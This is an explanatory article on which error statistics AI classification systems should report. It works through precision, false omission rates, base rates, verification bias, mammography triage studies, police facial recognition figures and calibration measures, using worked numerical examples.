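# Which Error Statistics an AI System Should Report About Itself, and to Whom

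## What an AI system can say about its own errors

Many AI systems sort cases into two groups. A system in a radiology department separates scans that may show a tumour from scans that look clear; one in a police van separates faces that resemble a wanted person's from everyone else's. Such systems make two kinds of error, flagging harmless cases and missing cases they should have caught. Error statistics summarise how often each kind happens, and most are a count of errors or successes divided by a count of cases.

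An error rate depends heavily on its denominator. From the same results, a developer can truthfully say that a system is wrong about 9% of the time or that about 91% of its alarms are false. People given different figures may make different decisions about a biopsy, a purchase or a lawsuit.

### One system, 10,000 scans

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check one scan from each of 10,000 patients for a tumour that 100 of them have. The base rate, which doctors usually call prevalence, is the share of cases that really are positive, here 1%. The system flags 90 of the 100 scans with a tumour, misses the other ten, and wrongly flags 891 of the 9,900 scans without one. If the hospital later learns the truth about every patient, which is harder than it sounds, it can put the results in a small table that computer scientists call a confusion matrix.

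| | Tumour | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (alarm) | 90 | 891 | 981 |
| Unflagged (all-clear) | 10 | 9,009 | 9,019 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The usual statistics all come from dividing one part of this table by another. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) maps 22 such measures, but six are enough here.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
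|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (90 + 9,009) / 10,000 | 91.0% | Of all scans, what share did the system get right? |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | 90 / 100 | 90% | Of the scans with a tumour, what share did it flag? |
| Specificity | 9,009 / 9,900 | 91% | Of the scans without a tumour, what share did it leave unflagged? |
| Precision (or positive predictive value) | 90 / 981 | 9.2% | Of the flagged scans, what share show a tumour? |
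| False discovery rate | 891 / 981 | 90.8% | Of the flagged scans, what share show none? |
| False omission rate | 10 / 9,019 | 0.11% | Of the unflagged scans, what share show a tumour after all? |

Three of these values are close to 91%, but they measure different things. For example, the system raises no alarm for 91% of healthy patients, yet about 91% of the patients it flags are healthy. Both figures can be true because healthy patients outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, so the 9% of them who get a false alarm are a far larger group than the 90 patients whose tumours the system found.

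Sensitivity and specificity give the chance of a correct output, given whether the patient has a tumour, whereas precision and the false omission rate give the chance that the patient has a tumour, given the output. A patient who has just received a result knows only the output, so they need the second pair to decide what to do next. The chance of a tumour is about one in eleven after an alarm (the precision) and about one in 900 after an all-clear (the false omission rate).

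Sensitivity matters more to a person choosing a system for a hospital, who has no single result to interpret and wants to know how many of next year's tumours the system will catch. Specificity indicates how many healthy patients will have needless follow-up. As Baygin and colleagues define them, neither rate changes when only the mix of sick and healthy patients changes, but precision does, so sensitivity and specificity are a fairer basis for comparing products tested at different hospitals. The buyer still has to convert the rates into counts. In the example, the hospital follows up 981 patients to find 90 tumours, or roughly eleven patients for each tumour found, and a clinic with too few biopsy slots may not be able to use such a system.

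### The system that never flags anything

Accuracy is the figure most people have heard of, but it is probably the worst of the six for rare conditions. A program that marks every scan as clear finds no tumours, yet it gets 9,900 of the 10,000 scans right. Its accuracy is therefore 99%, eight percentage points higher than the AI system's.

A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity in which the base rate sets the weights:

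accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

In the example, accuracy is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.91, or about 0.91, and specificity has 99% of the weight. If the system missed every tumour but its specificity stayed the same, its accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point. Baygin and colleagues constructed a similar case, in which a screening model that caught 80 of 100 positives had an accuracy of 94.9%, lower than that of a rule that never flagged anything.

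One common fix is balanced accuracy, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. It correctly ranks the AI system, at 90.5%, above the program that never flags, at 50%. But a reader who sees 90.5% may still trust the system's alarms, nine in ten of which are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early cancer in the gullet, objects to balanced accuracy because a small false-positive rate can still produce an unworkable number of false alarms when nearly everyone screened is healthy.

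### The same quarrel in public

London's Metropolitan Police and its critics have disagreed about how to calculate the error rate of the force's live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) gives the results of six trials. The software made 42 matches, of which the researchers, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, could confirm only eight with absolute confidence. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported an error rate of 81% by the researchers' calculation and 0.1% by the force's. A privacy advocate quoted by Verdict, a technology news site, said the rates differed because the researchers had divided the wrong matches by all matches,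 while the police had divided them by all the faces scanned.

The 81% is a false discovery rate, and a slightly harsh one, since it counts as an error every match the researchers could not confirm. The 0.1% is the number of false alarms divided by the number of people who walked past, which is not one of the six statistics above. Calculated the same way, the invented tumour system's error rate is 8.9%. This kind of rate is of very little help to an officer deciding whether to stop someone because of an alert.

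More recent figures illustrate the point better because the technology has improved so much. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were true, a precision of 99.5%, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) led instead with a false alert rate of 0.0003%, from ten false alerts in more than three million faces. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that a British Transport Police trial scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. That is also a rate of 0.0003%. One alert is far too few to estimate precision from, but the per-face rate was the same for a system whose alerts were nearly always right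 and for a trial in which no alert was.

The Metropolitan Police still publishes the per-face figure. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), its log of each deployment, records that one of the six alerts at Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August was false. It gives the false alert rate that day as 0.028%, because the cameras scanned about 3,500 faces. The log has no column for people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, so nobody can use it to calculate the system's sensitivity or false omission rate. Officers discover a false alert when they speak to the person, but a missed suspect just walks on. Hospitals have the same difficulty with patients they have sent home, which is why the two statistics that depend on misses are often the hardest to obtain.

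### The threshold

Most systems of this kind give each case a score rather than a yes or no, and someone picks a threshold above which the system flags the case. POST describes police software that scores the resemblance between two faces from 0 to 1 and disregards anything under 0.6. The Metropolitan Police's log for 2026 shows a threshold of 0.64 throughout.

Moving the threshold changes every statistic in the table, even though the underlying model stays the same. Baygin and colleagues applied several thresholds to one set of scores for 2,000 test cases, a tenth of them positive. At 0.28, the system caught 95% of the positive cases, and 35% of its flags were right. At 0.568, it caught 78%, and 70% of its flags were right. They then assumed that a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Under that assumption, the lower threshold did less total harm despite its lower precision, with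 274 units per 1,000 cases against 473.5.

A system may have low precision because its developers deliberately chose to tolerate more false alarms, since misses are worse. A reader who sees only the precision cannot tell whether this is the reason or the system is badly engineered. The statistics also have to come from the same setting. If a developer quoted the 95% from one threshold and the 70% from the other, the two figures together would describe performance that the system does not achieve at either threshold.

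### A record of past cases and a statement about this one

Every figure so far comes from a count of past cases that the developer, or an outsider like the Essex researchers, gathered and checked against the truth. When a screen shows "precision 9%" beside an alarm, the software is only displaying the result of that count, and it shows the same 9% beside every other alarm.

Per-case confidence is the probability, or a verbal equivalent such as "probably benign", that the system itself attaches to one output. It can separate cases that an aggregate statistic groups together. Suppose that the 100 highest-scoring of the 981 flagged scans contain 50 of the tumours and the other 881 contain 40. A patient in the first group then has a 50% chance of having a tumour, and a patient in the second has a chance of less than 5%. The precision of 9.2% is correct for the flagged scans as a whole but is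 a poor guide for either patient.

A single case can rarely show that a stated probability is wrong. If a system gives each of many scans a 70% chance of showing a tumour, about three in ten should turn out clear, so one clear scan does not show that the figure was wrong. Checking it requires comparing stated confidence with observed frequency over many cases. Agreement between the two is called calibration, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends reporting it wherever a decision maker will see predicted probabilities. Some scores are not probabilities. A facial similarity score of 0.64 measures how alike two faces are, and it does not mean there is a 64% chance that they belong to the same person.

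Chatbots make the two sorts of statement particularly easy to confuse, since both can appear as ordinary sentences. "This system answers 90% of such questions correctly" should be based on test results. "I am 90% sure of this answer" is text the model generated along with the answer, and it may or may not match how often the model is right.

### Who is reading

Four groups receive these figures and use them for different purposes. Laypeople, such as patients or users of a chatbot, usually see one result at a time and never see the full table. If they hear only that the system is "91% accurate", many will take an alarm to mean a 91% chance of disease, a misreading that psychologists have studied for decades. Experts who decide cases, such as radiologists, see hundreds of results. They need to know how far to trust alarms and all-clears in general, and they also need a way to tell a strong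 alarm from a weak one, which aggregate figures cannot provide.

People who judge fault afterwards, such as jurors in a malpractice trial, already know that an error happened. Suppose the system cleared a scan, the radiologist agreed, and the patient turned out to have a tumour. One lawyer can say that only 0.11% of the system's all-clears are wrong, while the opposing lawyer can say that it misses 10% of tumours. Both percentages describe the same ten scans, first as a share of 9,019 all-clears and then as a share of 100 scans with tumours. The choice between them probably affects how blameworthy the radiologist seems.

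Overseers, such as regulators, auditors and hospital committees, judge a system across many cases rather than deciding individual ones. They are best placed to ask for the whole table, but the rules do not always ensure that they get it. *Article 13* of the EU's AI Act, which covers information for organisations that use high-risk systems, requires providers to state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics". It names no particular metric, which leaves the first choice to the provider. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, does list examples, including accuracy, precision and recall. The list is open-ended, but none of the metrics on it measures how far a patient can trust an all-clear.

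## Precision and the false omission rate

Precision and the false omission rate both depend on how common the condition is among the people a hospital tests. The hospital therefore cannot copy either figure from a developer's brochure without knowing whose scans the developer used.

### Deriving the two rates

Bayes' theorem converts sensitivity and specificity into the two rates that a patient needs. The share of all patients who have a tumour and get an alarm is the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. The share who have no tumour but get an alarm anyway is (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). Precision is the share with true alarms divided by the share with any alarm:

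precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The same reasoning, applied to patients who get an all-clear, gives the other formula:

false omission rate = [base rate × (1 − sensitivity)] / [base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × specificity]

For the hospital's screening programme, the formulas give a precision of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or 9.2%, and a false omission rate of 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9009), or 0.11%. Both results match those from the table of counts.

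Suppose the hospital also uses the system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, in a clinic for patients with worrying symptoms, 10% of whom have a tumour. Among 10,000 such patients, the system flags 900 of the 1,000 with a tumour and 810 of the 9,000 without one. Precision is 900 / 1,710, or 53%. The system clears the other 8,290 patients, 100 of whom have a tumour, so the false omission rate is 1.2%.

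| Base rate | Precision | False omission rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.011% | 91.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.11% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 53% | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 91% | 9.9% | 90.5% |

As the condition becomes more common, the system's positive results are more likely to be correct and its negative results are more likely to be wrong. Its accuracy barely changes because its sensitivity and specificity are almost equal.

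The sum is quicker with odds. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines the likelihood ratio of an alarm as sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which here is 0.90 / 0.09 = 10. An alarm from this system therefore multiplies the odds of a tumour by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99 in the screening programme and from 1:9 to 10:9 in the clinic, where tumours are more common among the patients. An all-clear divides the odds by about nine in both settings.

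Precision and the false omission rate depend on the population tested as well as on the system. A developer who publishes either one should also state the base rate, who the patients were, the threshold, and the counts behind the percentage. Otherwise, a woman at a routine screening might read "precision 53%" and think her alarm is about six times as likely to mean cancer as it is.

### What counts as a low false omission rate

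Any false omission rate for a rare condition will sound excellent, including 0.11%. The program that marks every scan as clear has a false omission rate of exactly 1% at the same hospital, because its unflagged cases are the whole population. In general, a system that never flags anything has a false omission rate equal to the base rate, since the formula reduces to the base rate when sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1. Flagging patients at random gives the same result on average.

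A false omission rate should therefore be compared with the base rate. When 1% of patients have tumours, the AI system's all-clear lowers a patient's chance of having one to 0.11%, a real improvement. If only 0.1% of patients had tumours, the program that never flags would have a false omission rate of 0.1%. That is slightly better than the AI system's 0.11%, but the program would still be useless because it would detect no tumours.

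Medical papers often report the negative predictive value, the complement of the false omission rate, which makes differences even harder to see. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles. For ordinary digital mammograms, the negative predictive value was 99.8% for AI software at its stricter threshold and 99.9% for radiologists. The researchers called these figures comparable, but they correspond to about two missed cancers per 1,000 negative results for the software and one for the radiologists. Because the percentages are rounded to one decimal place, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1:1 to nearly 5:1. When fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, even a test that cleared everyone would have a negative predictive value above 99%.

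### Ruling out mammograms

Radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal scans, so several research groups have proposed letting AI remove the lowest-risk ones before a radiologist sees them. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 114,229 screening mammograms from one institution. The simulation used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year. A cancer diagnosis followed 864 of the scans within 12 months, a base rate of 0.76%. Radiologists had already read every scan in the normal way, so the researchers could compare the simulation with what happened without the AI.

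The paper focused on two thresholds. With each, a scan that scores at or below the threshold is ruled out (unflagged), and the rest go to a radiologist.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| False omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Ruled-out cancers as a share of all 864 | 5.7% | 25.8% |
| Retained scans without cancer | 98.9% | 97.8% |

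The base rate of cancer is 0.76%. A woman's chance of cancer is about a third of that after an all-clear at a threshold of 0.20, and about a sixth after an all-clear at 0.05.

The last row is a false discovery rate, and 97.8% would be alarming if each flag led to a biopsy. Here a flag only means that a radiologist reads the scan. Without the AI, radiologists would read every scan, and 99.2% of them are cancer-free. A precision of 2.2% can be acceptable when acting on a flag takes a few minutes of reading, so it is hard to judge precision without knowing what happens to a flagged case.

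The 0.20 threshold comes from Youden's J, a common rule that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The rule gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity, about nine cancers in this data, and a percentage point of specificity, about 1,134 healthy scans. In effect, it trades one more missed cancer for 131 fewer healthy scans that radiologists have to read. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but it should at least know about it.

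### Rates and counts of patients

The two false omission rates differ by 0.14 percentage points, which few readers would worry about, but the number of women whose cancers were missed is 49 in one case and 223 in the other. Counts can also mislead, because a system that rules out more scans will miss more cancers even if each all-clear is just as reliable.

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 rules out another 44,093 scans, of which 174 (0.39%) show cancer. This rate is higher than the average among scans ruled out at either threshold because the added scans are riskier. A hospital that has already accepted the lower threshold should weigh this rate when deciding whether to raise it.

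Misses can also be reported as a share of cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation in which AI triage cut radiologists' reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Mirai's 0.26% has a different denominator, so the two figures don't show that the Norwegian system was ten times worse. At a threshold of 0.17, which also removes about 70% of the reading, Mirai ruled out 125 of the 716 cancers that radiologists had detected, or 17%. The Norwegian system therefore missed a far smaller share of detected cancers, although it was a commercial product reading a more detailed kind of scan in a different population.

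### Gross, net and adjusted rates

Radiologists had missed 82 of the 223 cancers ruled out at the higher threshold and had recalled the other 141 women for further tests. Bernstein and colleagues call 223 / 85,220, or 0.26%, the gross false omission rate. Their net rate excludes the 82 cancers that would have been missed anyway, which leaves 141 / 85,220, or 0.17%.

A woman who receives an all-clear wants the gross rate, since a missed cancer is just as dangerous to her if a radiologist would also have missed it. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system wants the net rate, which covers the cancers it would miss because of the change.

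Comparing the gross rate with the radiologists' own false omission rate can mislead. Across the whole study, radiologists cleared 104,337 scans and missed 148 cancers, a rate of 0.14%. Mirai's rate at the lower threshold was slightly smaller, at 0.12%, because it would have ruled out only the easiest third of the scans. On those 41,127 scans, Mirai would have missed 49 cancers, while radiologists missed only 19.

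The adjusted rate accounts for cancers that radiologists may catch, but would otherwise have missed, because they have fewer scans to read and a higher proportion of those scans contain cancer. At the 0.20 threshold, the retained scans included 66 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. If they now found 30% of these, they would catch 20 more cancers, leaving a net loss of 121 and an adjusted rate of 0.14%.

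Bernstein and colleagues say that the 30% is hypothetical, and nobody knows whether it is right. The assumption strongly affects the result at the lower threshold, where radiologists had caught 30 of the 49 ruled-out cancers. They had missed 129 cancers among the retained scans, and 30% of those is about 39. Subtracting 39 from 30 and dividing by the number of scans ruled out gives an adjusted rate of −0.02%, which the paper rounds to zero and describes as no additional missed cancers. A probability cannot be negative, so the adjusted rate is not one. It measures the net change in missed cancers per scan ruled out, and a woman cannot use it to judge how reliable her own all-clear is.

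In the simulation, if radiologists found only 10% of their earlier misses, the hospital could remove about 21% of the reading with no net increase in missed cancers. If they found 70%, it could remove about 53%. Radiologists might also recall more healthy women, which would be a further drawback. These percentages are guesses, so Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the actual figure in a study where radiologists read scans both without AI and with AI at several thresholds. Until then, the net rate seems safer for a hospital to rely on, because it requires no assumption about how radiologists will change.

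### Why misses are hard to count

Doctors seldom order further tests after a negative result, so most missed cases go undetected. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. Most patients with a positive result get an X-ray of their coronary arteries, but few with a negative result do. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. The paper cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found this bias in 54% of them.

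Verification bias also distorts sensitivity and specificity. When doctors give the definitive test only to patients with a positive result, sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. Suppose the hospital in the example investigates all 981 flagged patients but only a random tenth of the 9,019 unflagged ones. It would expect to find one of the ten missed tumours and about 901 healthy patients. Using only the investigated patients, it would calculate sensitivity as 90 / 91, or 99%, when the true figure is 90%, and specificity as 901 / 1,792, or 50%, when the true figure is 91%.

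Multiplying the results from the random tenth by ten works on average, but it makes the estimate depend on one or two patients. More than a third of the time, the sample would contain no tumours, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. With two tumours, it would be 82%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* also finds, using simulations, that the standard corrections break down when there are few false negatives, and screening programmes aim to have few. The hospital would have to follow up about 9,000 all-clears to expect ten misses, but only about 109 alarms to expect ten true positives. Regulators can still ask for audit samples of unflagged cases if the samples are large enough.

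Finding no misses in a sample does not prove that the underlying false omission rate is zero. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (2020), an earlier rule-out study, the 1,829 scans with the two lowest risk scores included no cancers. As a rough statistical rule, the upper limit for the true rate is three divided by the number of scans, here 0.16%. When the researchers widened the group to 53% of all scans, they found seven cancers, a rate of 0.14%. The data therefore could not rule out that the smaller group was as risky as the larger one.

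Most mammography studies avoid extra tests by following women to see who develops cancer, which is cheaper but makes the result depend on the length of follow-up. Bernstein and colleagues waited 12 months and excluded women without a full year of follow-up in the same health system, so a cancer that appeared in month 14 did not count as a miss. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, counted certain scans as cancer-free only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. Few developers will want to wait that long, because they may have replaced the model by then.

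Waiting longer creates a different problem, since some of the cancers will have grown after the scan. Radiologists in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 scans from women who had received an all-clear and then were diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment. They judged that eight of the cancers had been missed, 19 of the scans had been correctly read as negative, and the other 19 showed only minimal signs. The number of errors is therefore eight, 46 or something in between, depending on whether an all-clear is a statement about the image or about the woman's health until her next scan. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review covering 447,676 examinations, results differed between studies at the same threshold, partly because some had established more completely than others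 which women had cancer.

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI software had scored as high-risk. Some had an additional MRI scan and others did not. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had what the researchers called an early detection failure, meaning a cancer that appeared between screenings, had grown beyond 15 mm or had reached the lymph nodes. With MRI, the figure was 4.8 per 1,000. Because the software had selected these women for their high risk, 26.1 per 1,000 is not the false omission rate of mammography in general. But an average rate for all negative mammograms would have greatly understated their risk.

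### Reporting sensitivity and specificity instead

Given these difficulties, a developer could reasonably publish only sensitivity and specificity and let each hospital calculate precision and the false omission rate for its own patients. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test "for all intents and purposes". A hospital that knows its own base rate can combine it with these two figures using Bayes' theorem, but it could not do the calculation from a precision figure alone.

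The argument assumes that sick patients at one hospital resemble sick patients at another, and that healthy patients do too, an assumption van Amsterdam (2024) makes explicit in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. Sensitivity depends only on how the system scores people who have the disease, and specificity only on how it scores people who do not, so under this assumption neither rate changes when a hospital has a larger share of sick patients. Van Amsterdam argues that the assumption is often a fair approximation for diagnosis, because the disease causes what the test picks up. A tumour, for example, should produce the same sort of shadow on a scan at any hospital.

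Prognosis is different because the inputs help to cause the outcome. Imagine a tool that flags people with high cholesterol, 30% of whom will have a heart attack, and clears everyone else, 5% of whom will. In a town where 200 of 1,000 people have high cholesterol, 60 of the 100 heart attacks occur among flagged people, so sensitivity is 60%. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 people have high cholesterol, 150 of the 175 heart attacks occur in the flagged group, so sensitivity rises to 86%, while specificity falls from 84% to 58%. In this simplified case, precision stays at 30% and the false omission rate stays at 5% in both places.

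Real data gives the theory some support. Van Amsterdam reused a review of heart disease models that compared how well each model separated positive from negative cases in its original study and in later ones. The change in this measure varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the 1,170 later studies tested diagnostic models, so this is weak evidence that diagnostic figures are stable. A score like Mirai's probably falls between the two types, because it reflects both cancers that are already visible and the risk of cancers that are not.

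A diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity also depend on which patients were studied, a problem Usher-Smith and colleagues call the spectrum effect. Many diseases range from barely present to obvious, and tests make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, so a study that compares very sick patients with very healthy ones will overstate both figures. In their hypothetical example, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection and expects 10% of the patients to have one. A study that took infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and uninfected ones from its orthopaedic clinic gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A study of the general population gives 72% and 92%. Using the second study's figures instead of the first's lowers the doctor's expected precision from 78% to 50% and raises the false omission rate about tenfold, from 0.3%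 to 3.3%. Both calculations already use the doctor's 10% base rate, so adjusting for the base rate would not have revealed the problem.

The clinic for patients with worrying symptoms probably has this problem too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that found sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with the base rate in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. In pooled analysis, specificity fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage point that the base rate rose. If the AI system followed that pattern, its specificity would fall from 91% to between 86.5% and 90% in the clinic, and its precision would be 43% to 50% rather than 53%. The 53% estimate is close enough for rough planning, but the hospital should replace it with results from its own patients as soon as it has them.

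A developer does not really have to choose between the two pairs of statistics. Anyone who has the precision, the false omission rate and the base rate can work out what share of cases the system flagged:

share flagged = (base rate − false omission rate) / (precision − false omission rate)

In the screening example, this gives a flagged share of 9.8%, or 981 of the 10,000 scans. Multiplying that share by the precision and dividing by the base rate gives the sensitivity, 90%, and specificity can be calculated in a similar way. Publishing the four counts in the original table, together with the threshold and the length of follow-up, would be simpler still and would let each reader calculate the rate they need.

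## Calibration curves and confidence in a single case

When an AI system assigns a confidence of 50% to a patient's scan, the patient has little reason to believe that figure until someone has checked many of the system's earlier figures against the truth. A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, shows the result of that check.

### Drawing the curve

A tester takes outputs that can be marked right or wrong and groups them into bins by stated confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, the tester plots the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of outputs that were right on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

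Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence. It gets 80 of the first group right and 60 of the second. On its calibration curve, the point at 60% confidence is on the diagonal, and the point at 90% is ten percentage points below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and hit rate, weighted by the share of outputs in each bin:

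ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |hit rate − average confidence|

For the chatbot, the ECE is (100/200) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05, or five percentage points. It would also be 0.05 if all 100 answers given at 90% confidence had been right, although the chatbot would then be underconfident. Someone who acts only on the 90% answers faces a gap of ten points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin, which they call the maximum calibration error.

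### What the bins hide

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out inside a bin. Suppose a second chatbot gives 82% confidence for 50 answers, 49 of which are right, and 98% confidence for another 50, 41 of which are right. It is less accurate when it is more confident. But if the tester uses bins 20 points wide, all 100 answers fall in the top bin, where the average confidence and the hit rate are both 90%. The ECE is then zero, whereas with bins ten points wide it is 0.16.

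Narrow bins hold fewer answers, so chance affects their accuracy more. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten answers at 80% confidence, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, that bin will show a gap of at least ten points between confidence and accuracy, which the ECE counts as error. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warns that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. A developer who reports an ECE should therefore report the bins and the number of outputs in each, which the curve doesn't show.

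Averages also hide differences between groups. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of disease to 100 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men but only 50 of the women turn out to have it. Overall, 70% have the disease, so the combined point lies exactly on the diagonal, but the estimate is 20 points too low for the men and 20 points too high for the women. The tester can find this only by drawing a separate curve for each group, which takes many more cases.

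The ECE measures absolute gaps, so for rare conditions it can stay small even when the scores are several times too low. Suppose the hospital's AI system gave its 9,019 unflagged scans an average tumour score of 0.11%, but 45 of them, or 0.5%, showed tumours. The hospital would have missed more than four times as many tumours as the scores implied, yet the gap would add less than 0.004 to the ECE.

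### Calibrated and uninformative

A program that gives every scan a 1% chance of showing a tumour is perfectly calibrated at a hospital where 1% of scans show one. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but patients learn nothing from it beyond the base rate. Similarly, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a reasoning model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but gives right and wrong answers the same confidence score.

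Such a program lacks discrimination, the ability to separate positive from negative cases, or right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training language models to state their confidence, reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason.

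A system can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. If a chatbot gave 51% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1. Someone who knew the pattern could use it to catch every error, but a reader who took the percentages literally would think each answer was about as likely to be wrong as right.

A third measure, the Brier score, is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Here is how the three measures compare for the first chatbot, for a version that always states its overall accuracy of 70%, and for a version that replaces "90%" with "80%".

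| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 90% or 60% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 80% or 60% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |

The original chatbot has a worse ECE than the one that always says 70%, but a slightly better Brier score. The Brier ranking seems right, because a user can tell that some of the original chatbot's answers are more likely to be correct than others. Replacing 90% with 80% fixes the calibration and leaves the AUROC unchanged, since the answers stay in the same order. A tester with a good record of past cases can therefore correct the numbers fairly easily, but improving discrimination usually takes a better model or more information about each case.

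### How individual scores add up to precision

When scores are calibrated, the number of tumours to expect in any group of scans chosen by score is the sum of the scores. Two formulas follow:

average score among flagged cases = precision

average score among unflagged cases = false omission rate

In the screening example, suppose the system assigned a tumour probability of 50% to each of the 100 highest-scoring flagged scans, which included 50 tumours, and about 4.5% to each of the other 881, which included 40. The average score of the flagged scans would then be (50 + 40) / 981 = 9.2%, which equals the precision. The scores of the unflagged scans would likewise average 0.11%, the tumour rate among those scans.

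With these formulas, a hospital could estimate how many tumours the system missed by adding up the scores of its unflagged patients instead of following them for years. The estimate is reliable only if low scores are well calibrated, and checking that requires following up patients who were given all-clears. If the system cannot detect a certain kind of tumour, it may give those scans scores close to zero, making the estimated false omission rate misleadingly low.

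The formulas can also fail when the system is moved to a new setting. If the clinic for patients with symptoms differs from the screening programme only in having a base rate of 10%, Bayes' theorem implies that a scan scored 50% has about a 92% chance of showing a tumour at the clinic, and a scan scored 4.5% has a 34% chance. Unadjusted scores would average 19% among the clinic's flagged patients, although the precision would be 53%.

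A per-case figure is most useful when it changes what somebody does. A patient at 50% probably needs a biopsy soon, while a patient at 4.5% might reasonably have another scan first. But the 50% describes the whole group of scans that the system scored at 50%. The program that gives everybody 1% and the system that gives this patient 50% can both be perfectly calibrated, so good calibration does not make a number the only correct probability for the patient. The 50% deserves more weight because it uses the patient's own scan.

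### Where a classifier's confidence comes from

A neural network that sorts images gives each category a raw score. A formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 4 for "tumour" and 0 for "no tumour" become 98% and 2%. The network's confidence is the larger probability, so it comes from the same calculation as the answer, with no separate check on whether the answer is right.

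Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They suggested, without claiming to have proved it, that this overconfidence comes from training, which rewards a network for giving the correct category a higher probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, and it carries this confidence over to new images that it gets wrong. Both networks are old image models, so the result provides little evidence about how well calibrated a current system is.

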